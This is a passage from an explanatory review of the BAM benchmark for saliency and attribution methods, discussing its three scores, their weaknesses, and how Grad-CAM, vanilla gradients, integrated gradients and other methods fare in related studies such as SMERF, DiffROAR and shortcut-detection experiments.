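In an appendix, Yang and Kim offer an alternative that averages the percentage changes instead of counting how many exceed a threshold:

(1/|X_corr|) Σ |(g_c(f, x + δ) − g_c(f, x)) / g_c(f, x)|

For the three pictures above, this average is (5% + 15% + 25%)/3 = 15%, and lower is better. It ranks the methods in roughly the same order as the IIR, so the order probably doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. However, one picture can dominate the average. If the saliency in one of 100 pictures rises from 0.001 to 0.101, a change of 10,000%, that picture alone adds 100 percentage points. The median change would be more robust.

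### What Yang and Kim found

Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient did best, as they did on the input dependence rate. The other methods had IIRs below 20%, failing on more than 80 of the 100 pictures. In the example maps, many methods clearly highlight the dog, guided backpropagation most of all.

Yang and Kim blame some of the failures on multiplying by the input image. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both do this, so changing the pixels can change their maps directly, even if the output stays the same. Yang and Kim therefore question the common practice of multiplying a map by the image before displaying it.

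Multiplying by the input can't be the whole explanation, because guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad don't do this and also failed. SmoothGrad's failure is odd, since it averages vanilla gradient maps and the vanilla gradient passed. The vanilla gradient may have passed partly because it is noisy. Its speckle may be spread so evenly that a region's average hardly changes with the region's contents, while SmoothGrad may remove the speckle and leave the outline of the dog.

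The integrated gradients result also has several possible explanations. The method's attributions sum to the difference in output between the picture and the baseline, so the patch can hardly have changed their total. The change in the region must have come from attribution moving between the patch and the rest of the picture, the removal of negative values, or the rescaling. Comparing the raw, signed totals inside the mask would separate the first explanation from the other two.

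A useless method can get a high IIR. One that drew the same bright spot in the centre of every picture would score 100%, because adding the dog would never change its map. It would score zero on both of BAM's other measures, so the IIR is informative only alongside them.

### Does an unchanged output mean that the patch is unimportant?

Yang and Kim call 1 − IIR a false positive rate, the share of pictures in which a map wrongly highlights something "functionally unimportant". But an unchanged output shows only that the patch has the same effect as the pixels it replaced, and those pixels may have mattered a lot.

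Suppose the bamboo behind the dog adds 3 to the score for "bamboo forest" and the rest of the picture adds 7, for a total of 10. The search might give the dog's fur fine stripes that the network treats like bamboo stalks, so that the patch also adds 3. The total is still 10, but the patch is as important as the bamboo was. A correct map would give the region the same attribution in both pictures, so it would rightly pass the IIR, but it would also highlight the dog.

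An unchanged output doesn't mean that the changed pixels have no effect. Jacobsen and colleagues changed the content of entire pictures while keeping every class probability the same. If the changed pixels had no effect, then no pixel in these pictures would have any, and nothing in the pictures would explain the network's confident answers.

In the bamboo example, the IIR still gives the right result, but it can also fail a correct map. Suppose the dog's fur adds 5 to the score and its face subtracts 2, so that the patch still adds 3 overall. BAM discards negative attributions, so the region's total rises from 3 to 5, and the map fails even though its attributions for the fur and the face are both correct.

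Redundant features cause a different problem, because a patch can change the correct attributions without changing the output. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, consider a picture with two features, either of which is enough to produce the output. Removing one doesn't change the output, yet it seems reasonable to give them equal credit. Suppose a network's score is 1 if it detects bamboo on the left, on the right or on both sides. With bamboo on both sides, each side gets a Shapley value of 0.5. If a dog then covers the bamboo on the left, the score is still 1, but the right side should now get all the credit. A correct map would therefore lower the left side's attribution from 0.5 to 0.

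The IIR would count that as a failure, because its formula ignores the direction of the change. This doesn't fit Yang and Kim's description of the failures as maps that wrongly identify the dog as important. Their example maps suggest that many of the failures were increases, but the published rate combines increases and decreases. Counting only increases would fix the redundancy case, but not the case with the fur and the face.

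A third picture, with the dog's region filled in plain grey, would help to tell these cases apart. If the scores still didn't change, neither the dog nor the bamboo it hid was necessary. If the scores fell, the dog was supplying evidence to replace the bamboo. A grey square is also unlike the images the network was trained on, so it would be worth trying other fillings, such as a blurred copy of the scene.

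### Why the patch differs from a common feature

The dog patch and the dogs in BAM's composites can look alike, but Yang and Kim expect them to affect a saliency map differently. Training on pictures in which the dog is uninformative should make the network's gradient with respect to the dog's pixels small, so the dog should get little attribution. The patch involves no training; the search finds a way to change the picture without affecting the output. Yang and Kim reason that the gradient stays fixed because the model does, so they expect the region's attribution to stay the same, whether it was high or low before.

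This expectation is more careful than the term "false positive rate" suggests. A map passes if the region has a saliency of 0.70 both with and without the dog, even though anyone looking at the map would think the dog was important.

The claim that the gradient stays fixed is wrong for most networks, because the gradient depends on the picture as well as on the fixed weights. For example, a model with two pixels and the output f(a, b) = a² + b² has the gradient (2a, 2b). At a = 1 and b = 0, the output is 1 and the gradient is (2, 0), which averages 1. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the output is still 1, but the gradient is (1.2, 1.6), which averages 1.4. Before any rescaling, the vanilla gradient's region attribution has risen by 40%, so it would fail the IIR even though it was calculated correctly.

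*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) shows that this happens in real image classifiers. In its experiments, slight changes to the picture drastically altered the explanation map while the output stayed constant. The paper describes all the inputs with the same output as a surface, which is a circle in the two-pixel example. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so its direction changes as the input moves along the surface, and changes faster where the surface curves more sharply. The paper derives an upper limit on how much the explanation can change, and this limit grows with both the curvature and the distance travelled. In networks with ReLUs, the surface has kinks, where the gradient can change direction abruptly.

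A large change in a gradient map may therefore accurately reflect a change in the gradient. Whether the map is also a bad explanation depends on what the user wants. Someone who wants to know why the network gave a picture a certain score might reasonably expect different answers for two pictures with the same score, since a network could recognise one bedroom by its bed and another by its wardrobe. Someone who wants a map that small, irrelevant changes don't affect has a good reason to prefer a stable method, even if the gradient did change.

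### Testing for no effect in every combination

Khakzar and colleagues use a stricter definition of an unimportant feature. They call a feature null if removing it never changes the output, whichever other features are present. For a picture with n features, this means checking 2^(n−1) combinations of the other features, which is far too many for a photograph. They keep the number small by using only two patches on a background of random noise.

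The first patch raises the score of a chosen class. The second, the null patch, raises the score of another class but leaves the first class's score unchanged. This must hold both when the first patch is present and when it is absent. BAM's patch doesn't have to meet the second condition, which rules out a patch that seems to do nothing only because another feature is already sufficient. The null patch is compared with plain noise, so it doesn't replace anything useful.

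They made 1,000 such pictures and measured how much attribution the null patch received relative to the total. Lower is better.

| Method | Null-feature score |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.835 |

Grad-CAM does well here, as it does on the IIR, but the vanilla gradient does worse than two methods that it beats on BAM's test. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that the vanilla gradient responds to every feature in the picture. That would explain both results, because a method that always gives a region some saliency can pass a test for change in saliency and still fail a test for zero attribution.

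The conference version of *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) reports that removing the null patches still changed the output by about 7% on average. That is too little to justify giving a patch most of the attribution. The pictures also look nothing like photographs, but the paper argues that an attribution method should identify what contributes to the output for any input. This is a fair standard for a method meant to explain the network's calculation, but the size of the errors could be quite different on photographs of real scenes, such as bamboo forests.

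## Which methods passed, and do other tests agree?

Only Grad-CAM did well on all three of BAM's scores. In this summary of Yang and Kim's results, "strong" means they name the method as one of the best on that score, and "weak" means it did worse than the best methods.

| Method | Model contrast (MCS) | Input dependence (IDR) | Input independence (IIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Strong | Strong | Strong |
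| Vanilla gradient | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| SmoothGrad | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Integrated gradients | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Gradient times input | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Guided backpropagation | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| TCAV | Strong | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A method can score weakly without failing outright. SmoothGrad came third on model contrast between the object and scene models, ahead of the vanilla gradient maps that it averages. Guided backpropagation's maps barely changed from one model to another, which is a worse problem.

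The number of pixel methods is six in the paper's introduction but eight in an appendix. The extra two appear to be guided Grad-CAM and the smoothed version of integrated gradients, which combine methods already counted.

Yang and Kim advise choosing a method by how well it scores on what matters most for the task, such as high contrast between models or few false positives. They don't name an overall winner. Their advice is useful only if a method gets similar scores on other networks and images.

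### Why the methods differ

Guided backpropagation probably responds so little to the model because it discards negative values as it carries a signal back from the class score to the pixels. If each step mostly adds up positive contributions, the signal gradually loses information about which class score it started from.

Suppose the signal is a pair of numbers, and each layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). One class's signal starts as (1, 0) and another's as (0, 1). After one layer they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are easy to tell apart. After three layers they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which are nearly the same. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that methods of this kind lose information in a similar way. The map's pattern then depends mostly on the layers nearest the pixels, which tend to detect edges. BAM's object and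 scene models started with the same weights, so these layers are probably still much alike.

The likely weakness of gradient times input and integrated gradients is that they multiply by pixel values, which Yang and Kim blame for some of the failures on IIR. If the gradient were the same at every pixel, gradient times input would reproduce the photograph, including the dog.

Grad-CAM's stability may come partly from the structure of ResNet-50. This network averages each of its last feature maps, A_k, over a grid of Z cells. It then multiplies each average by a weight w_k for the class and adds the results to a constant b:

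S = b + Σ_k w_k × (average of A_k)

The gradient of the score S with respect to any cell of A_k is therefore w_k/Z for every image. Grad-CAM uses these gradients as its weights, so its map changes only when the features do. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the cells of its map add up to S − b, so a patch that leaves the score unchanged also leaves this total unchanged. The patch could still move attribution from one cell to another, so this is only part of the explanation. The score also determines the total for integrated gradients, which failed the same test.

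Grad-CAM's coarse maps also suit BAM's large objects, because one bright patch can cover most of a pasted dog and give the region a high average saliency.

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) suspect a similar bias in a test called impact coverage. The test adds a patch designed to change the network's prediction and measures how well the highlighted area matches the patch. Coarse methods did best, perhaps because the test treats every pixel in the patch as equally important.

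### The same scores on a larger dataset

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* checks BAM's ranking most directly, because it applied two of the same scores to the larger eBAM dataset. Grad-CAM had the highest MCS on both ResNet-50 and VGG16, as in BAM, although its lead depends on how one measures the contrast.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* reports the share of pictures that fail the input dependence test. Subtracting that share from 100% gives results comparable with Yang and Kim's.

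| Method | IDR on ResNet-50 | IDR on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 91.0% | 80.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 79.9% | 97.3% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation (CEBP) | 79.7% | 71.7% |

The vanilla gradient does well on both networks, as it did in BAM. Grad-CAM, which was about level with the vanilla gradient in BAM, does less well here, ranking second on ResNet-50 and fourth on VGG16. Guided backpropagation ranks fourth on ResNet-50 and second on VGG16. All five methods beat the 50% that random maps would get, so even the lowest-ranked ones usually assign less importance to the object than to the scene it covers.

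The study also found that changing the settings could alter the ranking on the same network. It therefore warns against assuming that a ranking from BAM or eBAM will hold on other datasets.

It then ran other tests on ordinary photographs from COCO and PASCAL VOC. The methods tested included RISE, which hides random parts of a picture many times and gives more importance to the parts that were visible when the class score was high. The results below are averages over both collections and both networks.

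| Method | Insertion | Pointing game | Similarity between classes | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.754 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| RISE | 0.434 | 0.750 | −0.239 | 0.002 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.384 | 0.551 | 0.990 | 0.041 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.286 | 0.557 | 0.516 | 0.116 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.282 | 0.536 | 0.461 | 0.168 |

Higher is better in the first two columns. Insertion starts with a blurred picture, restores the highest-rated pixels first and records how quickly the network's confidence rises. The pointing game measures the share of pictures in which the map's brightest pixel falls on the object. As with any test of location, a map can score well by finding the object even if the network relied on something else.

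Lower is better in the last two columns. The similarity column gives the correlation between the maps for the most and least likely classes. Guided backpropagation scored 0.990, so its two maps are almost identical. For a photograph of a cat, it drew nearly the same map for "cat" as for "bed". This fits with its poor model contrast in BAM, since a method whose maps barely depend on the class can reveal little about the model's decision.

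Instability is the largest change in a map when someone adds slight noise to the picture. The vanilla gradient does worst on this measure, even though it did well on BAM's test with the dog patch. The two results are compatible because the instability test compares whole maps, while BAM compares the average over a region. If 1,600 pixels each changed independently by a typical 40%, their average would change by about 1%, well within BAM's 10% threshold. Real pixels don't change independently, but the example shows how a noisy map can have a stable average. The instability results are less certain than the others because they come from 50 pictures and depend strongly on the amount of noise.

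### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim, used a simpler set of composites. They put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on backgrounds with no animal, the network gave 97% of them the label of the animal paired with that background in training. It had clearly learned to use the background, which a useful saliency map should reveal.

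They compared the maps with two reference masks. One gives all importance to the background and none to the animal. The other is the same mask, adjusted to match the method's own map of the background without the animal. They scored each comparison with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Random maps scored almost exactly zero.

| Method | Background-only mask | Adjusted mask |
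|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of a picture. SmoothGrad squared takes a SmoothGrad map and squares its values. All fifteen methods in the study scored at least 0.78 on the adjusted mask, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps identify the misleading background.

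The adjusted mask is weak evidence for this, because it comes partly from the method under test. A method can score well by drawing the same background whether or not the animal is there. An edge detector would probably do well too, since most of the bamboo's edges stay the same. VarGrad has the best score on the adjusted mask and nearly the worst on the background-only one, so the choice of mask can greatly change a method's ranking.

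The background-only mask doesn't depend on the method, but using it assumes that the network ignores the animal. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on such pictures can also do well with the animal alone, so it's hard to say whether a score of 0.70 is better than 0.58. The study didn't test Grad-CAM, BAM's highest-ranked pixel method, so it can't confirm that ranking.

Guided backpropagation scored about as well as the vanilla gradient on the bird and dog pictures, where a method can succeed by tracing the background. A second experiment gave a very different result, which agrees with BAM. The researchers repeated the 2018 weight-randomisation test on VGG16, and guided backpropagation's maps again hardly changed when they randomised the higher layers' learned weights.

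Another experiment resembles BAM's model contrast test, but it has no known correct answer. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same training picture from two models, one that had learned its correct label and one that had learned a wrong label. The maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so they may be of little use for finding mislabelled pictures. But both models might have relied on the same part of the picture to give different labels, in which case similar maps would be correct.

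Whether a method passes can also depend on how researchers compare two maps. The study used pictures of clothing to compare vanilla gradient maps from a network trained on clothing with maps from one trained on handwritten digits. The maps had a structural similarity of 0.70, which suggests that they looked alike, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.001, so they were almost unrelated by that measure.

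### What people made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and maps from the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Model | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
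|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for the normal model as for the one that relied on the background. The other two methods did better, but some participants still recommended the faulty model. Most participants noticed that that model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, but they weren't sure enough to reject it.

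Participants rejected the model trained with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They may have been able to see this partly because many people can recognise common dog breeds. On a less familiar task, they might have relied more on the maps, for better or worse. The study included neither Grad-CAM nor guided backpropagation, so it can't show whether BAM's scores predict which maps help people most.

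Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV only briefly, in an appendix. Its scores for the background suggested that it might detect the misleading clue, but they say this needs much more testing. TCAV's strong result in BAM therefore has little independent support.

### Can the vanilla gradient be trusted?

The vanilla gradient scored well on input dependence and input independence, but other evidence conflicts with these results. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) cites BAM among several tests in which the vanilla gradient did better than more elaborate methods. The paper contrasts these with ROAR, which deletes pixels and retrains the network. In that test, the gradient did no better than a random ranking.

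A test called DiffROAR builds on ROAR. It ranks pixels by the size of their gradients, then trains one network on only the highest-ranked pixels and another on only the lowest-ranked. If larger gradients mark more useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. For standard ResNets on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the first network was less accurate whenever each network got fewer than 40% of the pixels, so the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful in those cases.

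Retraining leaves some doubt about what the original network used, so Shah and colleagues also made a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew the answer. Each picture has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top or bottom half, chosen at random, and a meaningless pattern in the other half. The networks labelled 99.99% of the test pictures correctly, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their answers. Yet the gradient highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

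When the digit was always at the top, the gradient highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient can also mark places where useful features appear in other pictures. They call this feature leakage.

They proved that this can happen in a simplified case. Suppose an input has ten positions and the useful signal is always in one of the first five. For an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer, the gradient can have the same size at all five positions and be zero at the rest. Only a fifth of the total then falls on the position that matters for a given input. The proof doesn't cover networks like ResNet-50, but the experiments with a smaller ResNet showed a similar effect.

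BAM pastes its objects at random positions, so feature leakage could occur there too. Leakage might help explain the vanilla gradient's low model contrast, because the object model's map could be bright wherever a dog might have been. It is also compatible with a high IDR, since a picture passes even if the dog is only slightly dimmer than the scene it covers. The vanilla gradient may reliably rank the dog below the scene without producing a map people can trust.

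The problem also depends on the network's training. Shah and colleagues repeated their tests on networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. For these networks, the gradient highlighted the digit rather than the pattern, and the top-rated pixels were more useful than the bottom-rated ones. The same attribution method can therefore be much more reliable for one network than for another, even when both are highly accurate.

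### Why there may be no single ranking

Tests can disagree even when each one works as intended. Suppose a network's score gets 3 points if feature A or feature B is present, and another 2 if feature C is present. With all three, the score is 5. Keeping only A gives a score of 3, while keeping only C gives 2, so A looks more important. But removing C lowers the score to 3, while removing A leaves it at 5 because B is still present, so by that test C looks more important.

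Researchers call the first criterion sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows by example that each of these criteria, and a third called infidelity, can reverse the ranking that another gives. More data wouldn't resolve such a disagreement, because the criteria define importance differently.

Gevaert and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran many attribution methods and tests on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified pictures from each. Most tests correlated only weakly with one another, and most ranked the methods inconsistently from picture to picture. Methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, scored best on some tests, while methods that produce finer maps scored best on others.

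The results also depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP is based on DeepLIFT and takes more compute. By most measures, it beat DeepLIFT on about 60% to 80% of ImageNet pictures, but DeepLIFT did better on most pictures of handwritten digits. Gevaert and colleagues recommend running the tests again for each new use. They left out BAM's scores because those are tied to a specific dataset.

They did find one consistent result, that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the weight-randomisation test on all eight datasets. This makes BAM's finding that guided backpropagation barely responds to the model one of its best-supported results, although the method did better on VGG16 in the eBAM study.

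Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, found more consistency within each test. They made two-by-two mosaics of ImageNet photographs, with two from the class to be explained and two from other classes. A good map should put its positive attribution on the first two. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently a score ranked the methods across mosaics. An alpha of 1 means every mosaic gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance.

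The share of positive attribution on the correct photographs had an alpha of 0.88 on ResNet-50 when the classes were cats and sports cars, and 0.71 across all ImageNet classes. On a smaller network, VGG11, the highest alpha was below 0.6. The methods still ranked differently on different scores, and none did well on all of them. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a consistent score can be misleading, because a method that highlighted a single pixel in the right photograph would score perfectly while explaining almost nothing.

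Newer studies report similar disagreements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) recommends using several different tests and reporting where they conflict, because a method that comes first on one often comes last on another. In tests on models that read documents, *DocXEval* (2026) found moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between some measures of faithfulness, but two measures had no correlation with the rest.

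*Does Explainability Transfer?*, published in August 2026, is the most relevant recent comparison for BAM. It tested thirteen attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven newer networks, most of them vision transformers or hybrids, using the same data and five measures. The rankings from ResNet-50 did not fully hold on the newer networks. Some gradient-based methods and relatives of Grad-CAM became much less stable on transformers that compare all parts of a picture with one another.

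Grad-CAM still located objects well on most of the transformers and took little computation. It did poorly on those with linear attention, a faster way of combining information from different parts of a picture, because their internal features don't form the spatial map Grad-CAM needs. All of BAM's networks are ResNet-50s, so Grad-CAM's three strong marks are weak evidence of how it would do on a transformer with linear attention.

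## What do the three scores leave out?

For saliency maps, all three BAM scores use only the region that the pasted object covers. But a network may combine evidence from several regions. It might recognise a bowling alley only if it detects both the pins and a polished lane, and a map that showed just the pins would misrepresent how it classifies the scene.

### Rules that combine several objects

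*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark that tests maps of networks that follow such rules. Its pictures are 64 by 64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background. The objects are a letter, a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The researchers make a "bucket" of pictures for each combination, label the buckets according to a rule and train a network on them. They leave out buckets for which the rule gives no label, such as pictures without a letter when the rule is about letters.

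Suppose the rule is that a picture is positive only if it contains both boxes. The three buckets with both boxes (with an A, a B or no letter) are then positive, and the other nine are negative. The researchers test the trained network on new pictures from each bucket. If it classifies the large box alone as negative and both boxes together as positive, whatever the letter, it is following the rule. A map of a positive picture should therefore highlight both boxes but not the letter. Across all the rules, accuracy was at least 90% in every bucket and usually close to 100%.

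Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar used seven rules. Two are simple because the answer depends only on the large box or only on the letter. The other five are complex and involve at least two objects. The researchers tested ten saliency methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

Their overlap score selects as many of a map's brightest pixels as the correct objects contain. It then divides the number of selected pixels that fall on the objects by the number of pixels in the selection, the objects or both. A score above 0.5 counts as correct, which is lenient. The large box contains 100 pixels and the small box 16, so a map that highlighted the large box and 16 pixels of background, but none of the small box, would score 100/132, or 0.76.

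Most methods averaged above 0.5 on the simple rules, but all of them averaged below it on the complex ones. Results were slightly better on a second score, the share of all attribution that falls on the correct objects. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT narrowly reached 0.5 on the complex rules. Grad-CAM dropped further, while the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did badly on both kinds of rule. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a person couldn't have worked out the rule from its maps.

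Some of the worst results came from conditional rules. Under one such rule, the answer depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter if it isn't. In a picture with the large box and a B, SMERF counts only the large box as correct. Thirteen of the 15 versions of the methods got their lowest score on pictures of this kind, and most gave more attribution to the letter than to the box.

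That standard is debatable, because the network would use the letter if the large box were absent. A method that considers such changes, as Shapley values do, could reasonably give the letter some credit. The rule about both boxes is a fairer test because the letter never affects the answer. One version of LRP succeeded on that rule in every bucket that had both relevant and irrelevant objects, but no method did so on any other complex rule.

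Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar say that BAM and the 2020 bird-and-dog study tested only simple reasoning, and that their own SMERF results for simple rules roughly agree with both. The agreement with BAM is very rough. Guided backpropagation does badly in both BAM and SMERF, but integrated gradients is among the best methods in SMERF and weak on all three of BAM's scores. The vanilla gradient is among the worst in SMERF but does well on two of BAM's scores.

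SMERF's black backgrounds may explain part of the difference. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel zero attribution, so all the attribution falls on the white objects. In a picture of the large box alone, the method would put all of it in the right place even if the network's weights were random.

Another SMERF test used photographs of baseball stadiums instead of the black background. Every method then scored far below 0.5 in its worst bucket, even on the simple rules, and the complex rules again produced lower scores. Scores also dropped from simple to complex rules with two larger networks, AlexNet and VGG16. SMERF therefore provides stronger evidence that maps get worse as rules get more complex than it does for any ranking of the methods.

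More recent studies report similar problems. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) extends the pair's earlier tests on data labelled by logical rules. In those earlier tests, every saliency method tested missed some of the necessary information in at least some cases. *GridVQA-X* (2026) tests explanations of models that answer questions about pictures. One method, EMAP, estimates how much of a model's performance depends on combining the picture with the question. For one type of question, its estimate fell from 0.82 to 0.67 as the questions became more complex, even though the more complex questions required more combining of picture and question.

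### Features that a map misses

A map can also avoid every false positive and still omit much of what the model uses. *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures these two errors separately. It defines soundness as the share of a map's attribution that falls on features the model uses, and completeness as the share of the model's evidence that comes from features the map highlights.

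Suppose a scene model's answer "bedroom" depends on a bed, a wardrobe and a window, but not on a dog pasted onto the bed. Two methods might divide their attribution like this.

| Part of the picture | Share of the model's evidence | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Wardrobe | 30% | 0% | 25% |
| Window | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Dog | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Method A has a soundness of 100% and a completeness of 50%, while method B has a soundness of 80% and a completeness of 100%. On BAM's input dependence rate, A passes if it gives any saliency to the piece of bed behind the dog, and B fails if the dog is brighter than that piece of bed. A would then score higher on BAM, even though its map would not show that the network uses the wardrobe and the window.

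The model contrast score can reveal some omissions. The object model uses the dog to classify the image, so a method that never highlighted the dog would be leaving out something important, and its contrast would be zero or less. But the score measures only the saliency on the object, so it can't reveal that a map has left out part of the bedroom.

The second column of the table is known only for invented examples. Li and colleagues therefore assume that a set of features contains more of the model's evidence if the model is more accurate with it. To measure soundness, they remove the features and then restore them in batches, starting with the highest attributions. If a batch hardly raises the accuracy, they count its attribution as misplaced.

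For example, suppose the first batch has 40 units of attribution and raises accuracy from 0 to 30%. The second has 30 units and raises it to 30.5%, and the third has 20 units and raises it to 60%. If a batch must add at least one percentage point to count, the second doesn't count, and soundness is (40 + 20)/90, or 67%.

The completeness test removes every feature whose attribution exceeds a chosen value, and a larger fall in accuracy indicates a more complete map. Both tests fill the gaps with values estimated from the remaining pixels, so that the pictures are less out-of-distribution.

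The soundness test can give the wrong result for features that affect the answer only in combination. Under SMERF's rule about both boxes, restoring the large box alone wouldn't change the answer, so its attribution would count as misplaced unless the small box was restored in the same batch. Li and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias and restore many features at a time to reduce it.

None of the methods they compared was best on both soundness and completeness. Grad-CAM was among the soundest, while Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the regions that most affect the output, was more complete. They recommend complete methods for uses such as clinical medicine, where missing a relevant feature could be dangerous. Grad-CAM's good results on BAM fit with its high soundness, but they don't show that it finds everything a network relies on.

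### Looking for an unknown shortcut

BAM gives its users a mask that marks the pasted object, such as a dog. But someone checking a medical classifier for a shortcut may not know what the shortcut looks like, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including BAM co-author Been Kim, tested whether explanations help in that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

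The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, they altered the training pictures of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding stripes or blurring the background. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same signal to test pictures that it had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of its answers switched to the altered class, they called the network a spurious model. A normal model had to switch less than 10% of the time for all three signals.

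They then compared saliency maps using the structural similarity index. In the results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag, similarity should be high in the first row and low in the others.

| Comparison | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged picture, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
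| Normal model's map of a tagged picture, against a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models' maps of a tagged picture | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| The two models' maps of an untagged picture | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row suggests that maps can confirm a visible shortcut if the user already suspects it and has pictures that contain it. Guided backpropagation scores highest in that row, but it also scores highest in every other row, because its maps change little between the two models. A test that used only the first row would rank it first. BAM's model contrast score avoids that mistake by comparing two models.

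The second row shows false positives, since the normal model doesn't use the tag. They were worse on the dog photographs, with scores from 0.73 to 0.81, which supports BAM's focus on them. All the methods did poorly at revealing the shortcut when the background was blurred.

The last row represents a user who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in this case. Scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that most methods drew fairly different maps for the two models, but the user couldn't conclude from a difference alone that a tag is responsible. In practice, the user also wouldn't have a normal model for comparison.

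It may be unfair to blame the attribution methods for this, because even a perfect map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. At best, it could highlight the place where the network looks for one. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes such a case, in which a network was trained on pictures of cats and cars, with a small white square in the top-left corner of every car picture. On test pictures without the square, Grad-CAM's brightest point was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler saliency map. The fixed position must have helped, because if the square had moved around as BAM's objects do, there would have been no single place to highlight. The textbook also warns that such maps expose a shortcut only if the user knows to check for one.

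Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, using the same five-point scale as in the 2020 study. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts but not others. These are the median ratings for the spurious model, which participants should have rejected.

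| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the model. TCAV requires the user to supply examples of a concept, so it can only test for problems the user already suspects. Its good model contrast score in BAM has the same limitation, because Yang and Kim had chosen dogs as the concept to test.

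Some newer methods search many explanations for a recurring pattern. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned to use four of them. The method clearly identified three of the four and gave no false alarms. It also flagged the fourth, wind, but described it only as a continuous sound. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups attribution maps of images in a similar way, though it relies on sensitive attributes the user already knows. BAM couldn't measure how well such methods find a shortcut, because its scores start from the object's known location.

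### From easy tests to hard ones

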